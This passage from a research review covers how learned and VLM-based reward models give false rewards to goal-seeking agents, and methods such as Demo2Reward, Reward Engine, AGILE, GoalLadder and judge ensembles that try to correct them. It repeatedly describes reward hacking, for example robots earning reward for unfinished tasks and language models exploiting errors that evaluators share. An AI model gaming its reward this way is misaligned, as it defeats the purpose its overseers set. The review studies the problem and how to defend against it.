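Averaged over the three games, BiMI improved the score by 67% for Pixl2R and 22% for ELLM-, but most of this came from Minigrid. In Montezuma's Revenge, BiMI alone helped only a little, because a stricter reward leaves the agent with little to learn from. Adding the novelty bonus helped much more. With Pixl2R, the combination scored 65% more than BiMI alone and 53% more than the novelty bonus alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that the rarer rewards act as fixed points and the bonus keeps the agent exploring between them. The agent also received far fewer rewards for falling off cliffs.

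With BiMI, adding the reward model to the novelty bonus clearly improved on the bonus alone in Montezuma's Revenge. In Minigrid the combination scored 1% to 4% more than the bonus alone, well within the variation between runs, so BiMI made a harmful reward roughly harmless. In Crafter the combination still scored 34% to 44% less than the bonus alone, and agents with only BiMI did worse than agents with no added reward.

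The frequency penalty itself lowered the scores in Crafter, from 10.7 to 8.0 with Pixl2R and from 11.1 to 9.4 with ELLM-, possibly because it reduces the reward for frequent successes as well as frequent mistakes. A player in Crafter has to repeat some useful actions, such as collecting wood, many times. Goals that stay achieved could have the same problem. If the kitchen robot loads the mug at step 30 of 100 and the mug stays there, the model correctly detects success on about 70% of steps, and the reward falls to 0.3, as it would if those detections were false.

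Giving the reward only once may also protect an autotelic agent less than it protected these agents, which had a list of instructions to follow and the game's own reward at the end. If an attempt has only one goal and ends with the first reward, one false reward is enough to make the agent stop early.

### Better instructions for the judge

Some false positives arise because the instruction is vague. Gumbsch and colleagues developed Demo2Reward, which rewrites the instruction until the judge makes fewer mistakes on a few demonstrations. It leaves the VLM's weights unchanged. The procedure runs before the robot starts training:

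1. A person demonstrates the task between 3 and 20 times and labels each frame according to whether the task is complete.
2. The method cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end one frame later each time. A demonstration of 100 frames gives 100 clips, most of which show an unfinished task.
3. The judge scores every clip using the current instruction.
4. A second VLM receives the instruction, the judge's error rates, a labelled demonstration and five clips that the judge got wrong. It proposes a new instruction.
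5. If the new instruction scores better on the clips, it replaces the old one. The search repeats this 100 times.

The score that decides between instructions is

true negative rate + 0.01 × true positive rate,

where the true negative rate is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects and the true positive rate is the share of finished clips that it accepts. A perfect instruction scores 1.01. One that recognises every success but also accepts 2% of the unfinished clips scores 0.98 + 0.01 = 0.99. An instruction that makes the judge reject everything scores 1.00, so the search prefers a useless judge to a slightly lenient one.

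The search rarely recovers once it finds an instruction that rejects everything. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore ran it ten times, using each of two models as the writer for five runs, and kept the best result. The table shows the judge's performance on the demonstration clips for four simulated tasks.

| Task | Successes recognised before | Successes recognised after | Unfinished clips accepted before | Unfinished clips accepted after |
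|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its place | 100% | 68.8% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% | 41.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Fit a nut over a peg (Assemble-Nut) | 0.6% | 14.9% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Fit a square nut over a peg | 33.3% | 6.7% | 1.4% | 0% |

The new instruction eliminated false positives in these clips on all four tasks. With it, the judge missed more successes with the can and the square nut, and fewer on the other two tasks. With the original instruction, the judge was nearly nine times as likely to accept an unfinished Assemble-Nut clip as a finished one, which helps to explain why the robot on that task earned more and more reward without ever succeeding.

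Rejecting every unfinished demonstration clip is only limited evidence that the judge is reliable. The search tried up to 1,000 instructions on clips from only three demonstrations, and many of these clips are almost identical. The clips also show only the early part of successful attempts, so none shows the robot dropping the can beside its place and driving away. A learning robot might produce this sort of failure, and the judge might accept it.

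Some of the instructions describe accidental features of the demonstrations. For the task of pushing a mug under a coffee machine, the chosen instruction requires a small green dot near the spout. Another refers to a blue stick as red, which apparently matches how the VLM perceives it. Two alternative instructions for closing a box require the box to be off the table, although the task is only to put the lid on. Robots trained with the alternative instructions did about as well as those trained with the original choice. But such cues could fail if the camera or the lighting changed, and Gumbsch and colleagues warn of this kind of overfitting.

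In simulation, robots trained with the new instructions performed better. On four tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, Demo2Reward outperformed every other VLM reward in the comparison, improving success rates by up to 40%, and came close to the true reward on the coffee task. It also helped on both tasks from a second benchmark, RoboMimic, including the square nut task, where the judge had recognised only 6.7% of successful clips.

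That result may seem surprising, since the gap between the two acceptance rates, t − f, fell from 0.32 to 0.07 on this task. The old false positives may have been systematic, so the robot could learn to repeat them. The clips may also understate how many successes the judge recognised during training, when it scored each attempt once, at the end, and the nut may already have been resting on the peg for some time. The 6.7% could also come from a single clip out of 15.

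Gumbsch and colleagues then trained a real robot arm to put a lid on a pot, using ten demonstrations to write the instruction. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about the same as with a hand-written check of the arm's position. The procedure adds no computation during training, because the robot uses the finished instruction with the same VLM.

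### Attacking the reward before using it

Demo2Reward tests its judge on attempts that people happened to record. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead creates attempts meant to expose mistakes in the reward. Its agents do office work, such as reconciling spreadsheets and writing reports. In one example, a weekly report gives a completion rate of 92% when the source data gives 78%. A check that the report exists would pass this report, and so might a language model that judges it as a whole.

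Three language models list what a good result requires, working first from the task description and then from three initial attempts. Another component turns each requirement into a check that anyone can rerun. Some checks are code, such as a program that recomputes the completion rate, and others are questions for a language model. Each check returns its verdict with the evidence, for example "expected 78%, observed 92%: fail". If the evidence is missing, the check can return no verdict, so the system doesn't count an unreadable file as a bad report.

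The system then attacks its own checks with three kinds of case. For the mug and the dishwasher, they might be:

- **Control:** the mug is in the rack, and the check should pass.
- **Error:** the mug is on the counter, and the check should fail.
- **Boundary:** the mug is on the open door, a near miss.

Separate language models label the cases without access to the checks or the reason for each attack. When a check disagrees with a label, the system proposes a repair. It accepts the repair only if the revised reward still agrees with every label it agreed with before, fixes at least one new failure, and returns a verdict on every stored case. For example, if the reward agrees with 40 of 50 labels, the system rejects a repair that fixes six cases and breaks one, even though the total would rise to 45.

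This rule ensures that repairs never lose an earlier agreement. In the example, it also limits the system to ten more repairs unless new attacks add cases. But a single case that no version can resolve blocks every later repair. When the attacks find no more failures or the budget runs out, the system freezes the reward. After that, the reward can no longer rise through a change in its own standard, but as Feng and colleagues point out, an agent can still exploit the errors that remain.

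Feng and colleagues compared the frozen rewards with the graders of two benchmarks. When a grader preferred one of two results for the same task, the reward agreed or tied in 82.3% of pairs on WorkBuddy Bench Office and 80.5% on Claw-Eval. Including ties makes this measure more lenient than the share of pairs that the reward ranked correctly. The system may also have used some of these results to build the rewards, so the figures don't measure agreement on new results. They do not report false positives and false negatives separately, so we don't know how often the rewards missed successes.

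The agents used the rewards to revise their work and to choose among three candidates. The share of tasks on which they succeeded in all three runs rose from 45.0% to 54.0% on the first benchmark and from 78.4% to 83.7% on the second. Agents that always delivered the revised version did even better on this measure, at 56.0% and 87.5%, but their average scores were lower. The process needs many more model calls than a single attempt, and Feng and colleagues did not compare it with other uses of the same number of calls.

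No policy was trained on these rewards, so the results provide little evidence about reward hacking. Choosing among three candidates selects for errors in the reward much less strongly than training does. If the errors follow a bell curve, the largest of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.9 for the largest of 10,000.

#### When the test labels are wrong

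The rule for repairs protects wrong labels as well as correct ones. If the language models label a mug on the open door as inside the dishwasher, the system will preserve a reward that matches that label. Language models also write the requirements and the checks, so the same mistake may appear in all three. Feng and colleagues did not measure how often their models mislabelled cases.

Human labels contain errors too. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert rechecked 30 runs that people had marked as successful in AgentRewardBench, a collection of attempts by web agents, and judged 8 of them to be failures. In one, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose a mattress with a phone screenshot.

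Errors like these would undermine a threshold set from known successes. If 27 of 100 supposed successes are really failures, in line with the expert's finding, a threshold that accepts 90 of the 100 rejects only 10, so it accepts at least 17 of the failures.

### Goals invented after training has begun

Most of these methods rely on someone collecting information about a task in advance. When an agent invents a goal during training, much of this information doesn't exist yet.

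| Method | What it needs for a goal | Successes missed in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | An observation of the goal | Nearly all, before relabelling |
| Confidence threshold (VLAW) | A judge; Guo and colleagues first fine-tuned theirs on labelled attempts | 12 of 22 |
| BiMI | Known successes to set the threshold | Limited to about α if new successes resemble the known ones |
| Demo2Reward | 3 to 20 labelled demonstrations | 31% to 93% of finished clips on four tasks |
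| Reward Engine | A task description and a few attempts | Not reported |

Exact matching works for an invented goal if the goal is an image the agent has already observed. It can't score a goal given as a sentence, such as "tidy the mugs", without a picture of the result.

BiMI and Demo2Reward need successes, which are scarce before the agent has trained on a goal. If the robot reaches a new goal in 1% of attempts, it needs about 2,000 attempts to collect 20 successes, and someone has to pick them out. The agent could reuse a threshold from older goals, but then the guarantee no longer holds, because scores may not mean the same thing for different goals. Gumbsch and colleagues found that even for successful demonstrations of the same task, scores from RoboCLIP, which compares the codes of two videos, differed by a factor of up to 1,000.

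A VLM's probability of "yes" at least has the same scale for every goal, so an agent can apply a strict threshold to a goal it has just invented. *TOPReward* ranked attempts by this probability, and even a model with 8 billion parameters ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 93.9% of the time. A small robot arm was still unreliable when the researchers used the scores to weight the demonstrations it learned from. It scored 3 out of 10 at putting a toy car in a box and 2.33 out of 10 at stacking cubes, compared with 2 and 1 when it copied the demonstrations without the weights.

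*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) also needs no demonstrations. Its reward model estimates the chance of success throughout an attempt. In one failed attempt to put a bowl on a plate, the estimate rose when the robot lifted the bowl, fell when the placement became unstable, and stayed low after the bowl tipped over. A reward like this could correct an early mistake before the attempt ends.

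Reward Engine comes closest to what an invented goal requires, because it builds a separate reward from a description and a few attempts. It is easier to use on a computer than in a kitchen. A program can create a near miss by editing one cell of a spreadsheet, but a robot would have to place the mug on the dishwasher door, or the system would need a realistic image of it there.

Stricter rewards are especially risky for new goals because the agent may receive no reward at all. Suppose the robot has reached a goal three times. If the judge misses successes at random at the rate in Guo and colleagues' test, the chance that it misses all three is about 16%. At the rate for the square nut, the chance is 81%. Lowering the threshold would produce more false rewards, and the agent cannot find the right balance without labelled attempts at the new goal. Unless someone demonstrates the goal, those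 attempts have to come from the agent itself, after it has started to train on the reward.

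## Correcting the reward while the agent learns

An agent's own attempts are good evidence about its reward model because they show where the agent is collecting rewards. If the kitchen robot has started leaving mugs beside the dishwasher, its recent experience includes many images of mugs there. Retraining the reward model on those images could teach it to stop rewarding them.

The policy takes time to adjust to such a change. Suppose the robot has been getting a false reward of 0.1 at every step beside the dishwasher. With a discount factor of 0.95, it values staying there at 0.1 / 0.05 = 2. Once the false reward stops, each full update multiplies that estimate by 0.95, so the estimate takes 45 updates to fall by 90%. If the reward model keeps changing, the policy is always learning from value estimates that are partly based on earlier rewards. Freezing the reward, as Reward Engine does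 once its attacks are over, avoids this problem but leaves every remaining error for the agent to find.

Stored experience also goes out of date if it includes the old rewards. Singh and colleagues therefore stored the states without rewards and scored them with the current classifier each time the agent trained on them.

### The agent's attempts as examples of failure

The simplest way to retrain a reward model is to label everything the agent does as a failure. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) starts from this idea in AGILE, a system for agents that follow written instructions. AGILE trains a success classifier alongside the policy. An expert supplies the positive examples in advance, each an instruction paired with a state that satisfies it. The negative examples are states from the agent's recent experience, each paired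 with the instruction the agent was following. The classifier minimises cross-entropy loss, averaged separately over the two sets so that they count equally. The agent gets a reward of 1 when the classifier's probability of success, D, is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

This loss counteracts exploits. If a robot keeps leaving the mug beside the dishwasher, that state appears often among the negative examples and never among the positive ones, so training lowers the state's score.

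The trouble starts when the robot learns to load the dishwasher, because its successes then become negative examples too. If a state makes up a share *e* of the expert's examples and a share *a* of the agent's states, the loss is lowest when

D = e / (e + a).

Suppose a share p of the agent's states are successes that look just like the expert's. The best score for a success is then 1 / (1 + p), which is 0.99 when p is 1%, 0.67 when p is 50% and 0.5 when every state is a success. Failures should always score 0, so an ideal classifier would still rank successes above failures. A real classifier can reduce its loss further by using accidental differences between the expert's images and the agent's, such as lighting. It may then give low scores to the agent's successes.

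### Discarding the highest-scoring attempts

To remedy this, Bahdanau and colleagues ranked each batch of the agent's states by score, discarded the higher-scoring ones as probable successes, and used only the lowest-scoring share ρ as negative examples. They found that a ρ of 25% worked best, which meant discarding three quarters of the states.

Bahdanau and colleagues tested AGILE in a grid world with 990 instructions, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. AGILE's agent reached a success rate of 99.5%. An agent with the true reward and an extra training task reached 99.9%, but without the extra task it learned more slowly than AGILE's agent. They suggest that AGILE's early mistakes helped. In the first 20 million steps, the reward model gave many false positives (20% to 50%, depending on ρ), and it became stricter as it improved. Rewards were therefore easy for the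 agent to get at first and harder later. A fixed reward with the same errors would not have become harder in this way.

With larger values of ρ, the agent learned faster at first but got worse after 100 to 200 million steps. The classifier's false positives increased while its false negatives stayed below 3%, although one might expect mislabelled successes to make it miss more successes. Perhaps a classifier that has to separate two sets of successes relies on features that have little to do with the goal.

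Discarding high-scoring states can also leave an exploit uncorrected. If the classifier gives a high score to a mug beside the dishwasher, the filter removes that state as a probable success. In a batch of 100 states with 10 real successes, a ρ of 25% discards 75 states, at least 65 of them failures, including the failures the classifier scores highest. Bahdanau and colleagues warn that a low ρ can remove the most informative negative examples. They recommend tuning ρ for each task, which an agent can't easily do for a goal it has just discovered.

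AGILE also needed a lot of positive examples. It worked best with more than 100,000, and with 8,000 the success rate was 60%. But the examples did not have to cover every instruction, since the agent did equally well on the 10% of instructions that the researchers kept out of training.

The trained reward model could also serve as a fixed reward for a while. When Bahdanau and colleagues made all red squares immovable, the agent's success rate on instructions about them fell from 98% to 52%. Further training with the frozen reward model raised it to 69.3%.

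### Treating attempts as unlabelled

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argued that the agent's attempts should have no labels, since they are a mixture of successes and failures. Their classifier needs an assumed share of successes in that mixture, η. Let E be the expert's successes and A the agent's states. L₁ is the average loss when the states count as successes, and L₀ is the average loss when they count as failures. The total loss is

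loss = η · L₁(E) + max( −β, L₀(A) − η · L₀(E) ).

The subtraction estimates the loss on the agent's failures without requiring anyone to pick them out. Suppose η = 0.3 and the average loss from labelling states as failures is 0.8 for the agent's states and 2.0 for the expert's. If the agent's successes resemble the expert's, they account for 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.6 of the 0.8, and its failures account for the other 0.2. A flexible network can memorise the expert's examples and drive this difference below zero, which is impossible for a real loss. The max term limits this, with β as a small tolerance.

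Xu and Denil compared this loss with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a 2016 method that inspired AGILE and treats all the agent's behaviour as negative. They trained a simulated figure to walk and a simulated arm to lift a toy banana or stack two cubes. Both methods came close to the expert at walking. The new loss also came close at lifting, where the arm learned much faster than with GAIL. At stacking, the new loss did much better than GAIL but fell short of the expert. The classifiers' scores on held-out demonstrations support the explanation. During the lifting task, GAIL's classifier accepted fewer and fewer of these demonstrations, although it kept accepting the ones it had trained on. The classifier trained with the new loss accepted every demonstration in both sets.

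The classifier tended to reject everything when Xu and Denil set η too low, and to accept everything when they set it too high. The best value for lifting was 0.5. They kept η fixed even though the true share of successes starts near zero and rises, and the classifier still accepted more of the agent's states as the agent improved. So η may not have to match the success rate throughout training. An agent with thousands of goals would still need a suitable value for each, and Xu and Denil left choosing η automatically to later work.

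The same loss can also be used to train a reward that then stays fixed. In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model once on recorded attempts, scored the recordings with it, and then trained a policy on them. On a task of stacking a toy banana, the policy scored 257, compared with 232 when the reward model treated unlabelled attempts as failures and 300 with the true reward. A fixed reward is safer here because the agent can't visit new states that the model overrates. An autotelic agent, however, has to visit new states to discover goals.

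### Swapping the instructions

An agent with many goals provides another source of failure examples. An attempt that succeeds at one instruction usually fails at a different one, so a recording of an agent walking to a yellow key can serve as a failure for "go to the green ball". Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) built their negative examples this way in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, and Lee and colleagues later used much the same method to make failures for RoboRewardBench.

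Żołna and colleagues first measured how much the mislabelled successes mattered. In BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, they used the true reward to remove the agent's successes from the negative examples, but didn't give that reward to the agent. The table shows success rates with about 2,000 to 5,500 demonstrations per task, 1/64 of the number simple copying needed to solve it.

| Training | Go to an object | Pick up an object by its location | Put one object next to another |
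|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrations | 67.3% | 65.2% | 26.8% |
| All attempts as failures | 52.3% | 60.4% | 26.9% |
| All attempts except true successes as failures | 99.5% | 98.2% | 66.7% |
| Attempts with swapped instructions as failures | 90.3% | 89.5% | 91.4% |
| Swapped instructions, plus unfinished demonstrations | 98.9% | 96.5% | 98.2% |

Removing the mislabelled successes nearly doubled the success rate on the first task and more than doubled it on the third. Swapping instructions worked even better on the third task, although it used no true rewards, possibly because the classifier had to relate each attempt to its instruction. The same kind of behaviour could be a success under one instruction and a failure under another.

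Swapping has two weaknesses. The classifier never learns from the agent's failures under the instruction it was following, so the agent may exploit the classifier's errors on them. The classifier can also reject an attempt without using anything the agent did, for example when the swapped instruction mentions a green ball and there isn't one in the room. Żołna and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier, the "Done Detector", to tell complete demonstrations from ones cut short, and averaged the two rewards. A demonstration cut short just before the end might show a mug close to the dishwasher, but not one that had fallen behind it, because no demonstrator would leave a mug there.

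Swapping is less reliable when goals overlap. Putting the last mug in the dishwasher may also clear the counter, so swapping those two instructions would turn a success into a false negative. If a state satisfies 5 of the 192 goals that IMAGINE's simulated partner describes, a random swap would be wrong only about 2% of the time. But the mistakes would all involve closely related goals, which are the hardest for a reward model to tell apart.

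### Asking a person about the highest-scoring states

A few human labels can greatly improve a learned reward if the agent asks about the right states. At regular intervals, the robot used by Singh and colleagues showed a person the state with the highest predicted probability of success since the last question, and the person answered yes or no to whether it was a success. If the classifier has begun to overrate mugs beside the dishwasher, this state is likely to show a mug there. Singh and colleagues found that a common alternative, asking about the states where the classifier is least certain, worked poorly because they needed a classifier that the policy couldn't exploit, rather than one that was accurate everywhere.

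They combined these questions with VICE, a method from 2018 that uses all the agent's states as negative examples. When the questions are used alone, each "no" can remove a false positive. VICE already treats the state as a negative example, so a "no" adds nothing, but a "yes" adds a new positive example and helps correct a false negative.

A real robot arm learned three tasks from camera images, starting with 80 images of success for each. Singh and colleagues then ran 10 trials per task.

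| Reward | Push a mug onto a coaster | Drape a cloth over a box | Put a book on a shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier fixed before training | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Questions only | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE only | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| VICE and questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| *Questions asked* | *25* | *50* | *75* |

Training took 1.5 to 4 hours per task, and the person labelled fewer than 1 in 200 of the states the robot visited. The fixed classifier failed on every task, which is strong evidence for correcting rewards during training, at least for small classifiers of the kind used in 2019. The exact size of each method's benefit is less certain, because each success rate is based on only 10 trials.

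This rule for choosing questions selects the highest-scoring state, so it will almost never select a success that the classifier scores near zero. If the classifier doesn't recognise blue mugs, the robot could load one correctly and the person would probably never see the image.

### Ranking states by comparison

A vision-language model can replace the person if the method tolerates its mistakes. Zakharov and Whiteson (2025), in *GoalLadder*, asked Gemini 2.0 Flash which of two images was closer to completing an instruction, and used many such comparisons to find an image for the agent to aim at. The agent repeats four steps:

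1. It makes an attempt with its current policy.
2. The VLM compares a few images from the attempt with the best candidate so far. Any image it prefers joins a list of candidates.
3. The VLM compares pairs of candidates, and each comparison changes their ratings.
4. The agent trains to reach the top-rated candidate. Its reward is the negative distance between image codes, as in RIG.

The ratings follow the Elo system from chess. If candidates *i* and *j* have ratings eᵢ and eⱼ, the expected score of *i* is

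Eᵢ = 1 / (1 + 10^((eⱼ − eᵢ)/C)),

and after the comparison its rating becomes

eᵢ + T · (Sᵢ − Eᵢ).

In the standard chess version, Sᵢ is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and C is 400. T limits how far one result can move a rating, so later answers can undo the effect of a wrong one.

If the VLM repeatedly compares the same two images and prefers the better one with probability q, the gap between their ratings settles around C · log₁₀(q / (1 − q)). In the tests by Chen, Chen and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the better of two drawer images 84% of the time, so the better image would lead by about 290 points. CLIP was right only 7% of the time on the same task, so the worse image would lead by about 450 points. Repeated comparisons therefore average out occasional mistakes, but they reinforce the wrong ranking when the model is usually wrong about a pair.

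Zakharov and Whiteson tested GoalLadder on two simple control problems and five simulated robot tasks, with three training runs each. It succeeded about 95% of the time on average, compared with about 45% for the best competing method, which also used Gemini 2.0 Flash but trained a reward model on its preferences. Both methods got the same number of comparisons, and the competing method may need more to work well. GoalLadder did almost as well as agents trained with the simulator's own reward, and did better at opening a drawer, where those agents sometimes reached the drawer but never learned to pull the handle.

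The method also limits how often the reward changes. The target can change only once every 5,000 steps, and the agent then rescores all its stored experience against the new target. This prevents a brief error in the ranking from disrupting training.

GoalLadder assumes that a single image can show success, so it can't handle a task such as "open the dishwasher and close it again". It also relies on distances between images, so a robot can get closer to the target image just by moving its arm to the right place. This didn't prevent success on the five robot tasks, perhaps because the arm has to be near the drawer or window to move it.

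### Disagreement among reward models

The methods so far use new examples or comparisons to find reward errors. An agent could also train several reward models and check where they disagree. Colas and colleagues proposed this in 2020 as a way for IMAGINE to filter out meaningless goals. Each reward model would score the same set of attempts at an invented goal. The scores should agree if all the models had generalized correctly from related goals, and would probably differ if the goal was nonsense.

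They did not test the idea, which would measure how clear a goal's meaning is more than whether the goal is possible. The models could all learn that "grow" means getting bigger and correctly score every lamp as not having grown. Because their scores would agree, the filter would keep an impossible goal. The filter might also remove a possible goal, such as "grasp any flower". IMAGINE's encoder kept random starting weights for the unfamiliar word "flower", so models with different random weights could score that goal differently.

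Researchers have also used ensembles to correct the reward itself. In 2019, Xu and Denil tried taking the lowest score from several reward models. On the walking task, this helped at first, but the policy soon got worse because it had reached states where none of the models was reliable.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied ensembles of five reward models for language models. The reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data, but their scores diverged more as training changed the language models' answers. Averaging the scores, or combining them more cautiously, gave better results than using a single reward model. Ensembles worked best when their members had been pretrained separately, even if only the random seed differed. Some failures remained with every ensemble. Models trained to be helpful overused stock answer formats, and those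 trained to write factual summaries made them too short, because all the reward models gave these habits high scores.

More recent ensembles have had the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation (2026)* trained a language model on school mathematics with rewards from several evaluators. The combined reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, but late in training it kept rising while the model's true accuracy fell. Zhou's three judges came from different companies but still accepted many of the same wrong answers.

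#### Why shared errors escape

A formula in Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, shows how quickly the benefit of extra judges runs out. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ (here a correlation, not AGILE's share of negatives), the variance of their average error is

σ² · ( 1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J ).

With ρ = 0.5, five judges give a variance of 0.6σ², and adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.5σ², the variance that two independent judges would give. In the earlier example with 10,000 useless ways to handle a mug, the highest score was about 3.9 standard deviations too high. If the errors follow a bell curve, five independent judges would reduce this to about 1.7, but five judges with a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it only to about 3.0.

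Disagreement among judges can't reveal the part of the error that they all share. If three judges all give a score of 0.9 to a mug on the open dishwasher door, the true score could be 0.9, or it could be 0 with all three overrating the mug by 0.9. Afrin and Shihab prove in general that, without outside information or further assumptions, the judges' scores can't identify a shared error. Adding a single stronger judge doesn't solve this, because its own mistakes would look like errors shared by all the others. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside checks that work in different ways, such as an exact program and a judge from outside the ensemble.

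This makes disagreement less useful for choosing which attempts to show a person. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing examples this way did no better than choosing at random. Singh and colleagues' rule has an advantage here because it can select a state that every judge overrates.

### Updating rewards for many goals

Several methods from 2026 update the reward continuously, though mostly for models that generate text or video. *CoRe (2026)* keeps refitting a video generator's reward model on the generator's latest samples. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties (2026)* changes less of the reward. A language model looks for suspicious patterns in a policy's answers, especially those that training is reinforcing, and writes a penalty for each one. A judge then checks later answers for these patterns. The system drops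 a penalty when the policy no longer triggers it, which keeps the list of penalties short. But the penalty may be the reason the behaviour stopped, so the system must be able to detect the behaviour again if it returns.

Changing the reward doesn't necessarily bring it closer to the true one. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models (2026)* warns that a policy and its evaluator can settle into a new form of reward hacking that is harder to see. It also cites work in which a model's self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable evaluator without human preference data.

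*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL (2026)* instead screens the experience the agent learns from. The agent uses its current estimate of returns to compare the policies it would have with and without each new step, and rejects the step if including it lowers the estimated return. This reduced reward hacking in grid worlds and simulated robots, but the agent needed some initial data without hacking, which may not exist for a goal it has just invented.

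The number of corrections needed grows with the number of goals unless goals can share them. LMA3 collected about 9,000 differently worded goals. At 25 to 75 questions each, Singh and colleagues' method would need between 225,000 and 675,000 human answers. GoalLadder used about 4,500 comparisons per robot task, so 9,000 goals would need about 40 million. AGILE and the BabyAI agents used one reward model for all their instructions, so a correction about mugs on the dishwasher door might also apply to bowls. The same correction might wrongly lower the reward for "put the mug on the dishwasher door".

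An agent also has to keep attempting a goal to produce evidence that its reward is wrong. Once the robot has learned to earn a false reward 90% of the time and its measured progress has stopped, a rule based on learning progress moves it on to other goals. If a correction for another goal then happened to fix this reward too, the robot's measured success rate would drop from 90% to almost zero over its next few attempts. A rule that uses the absolute change in success rate would then make the robot practice the goal again. GRIMGEP's rule would miss the drop because it rescores old attempts with the current reward model. Old and new attempts would both count as failures, so the robot would appear never to have made progress on the goal.
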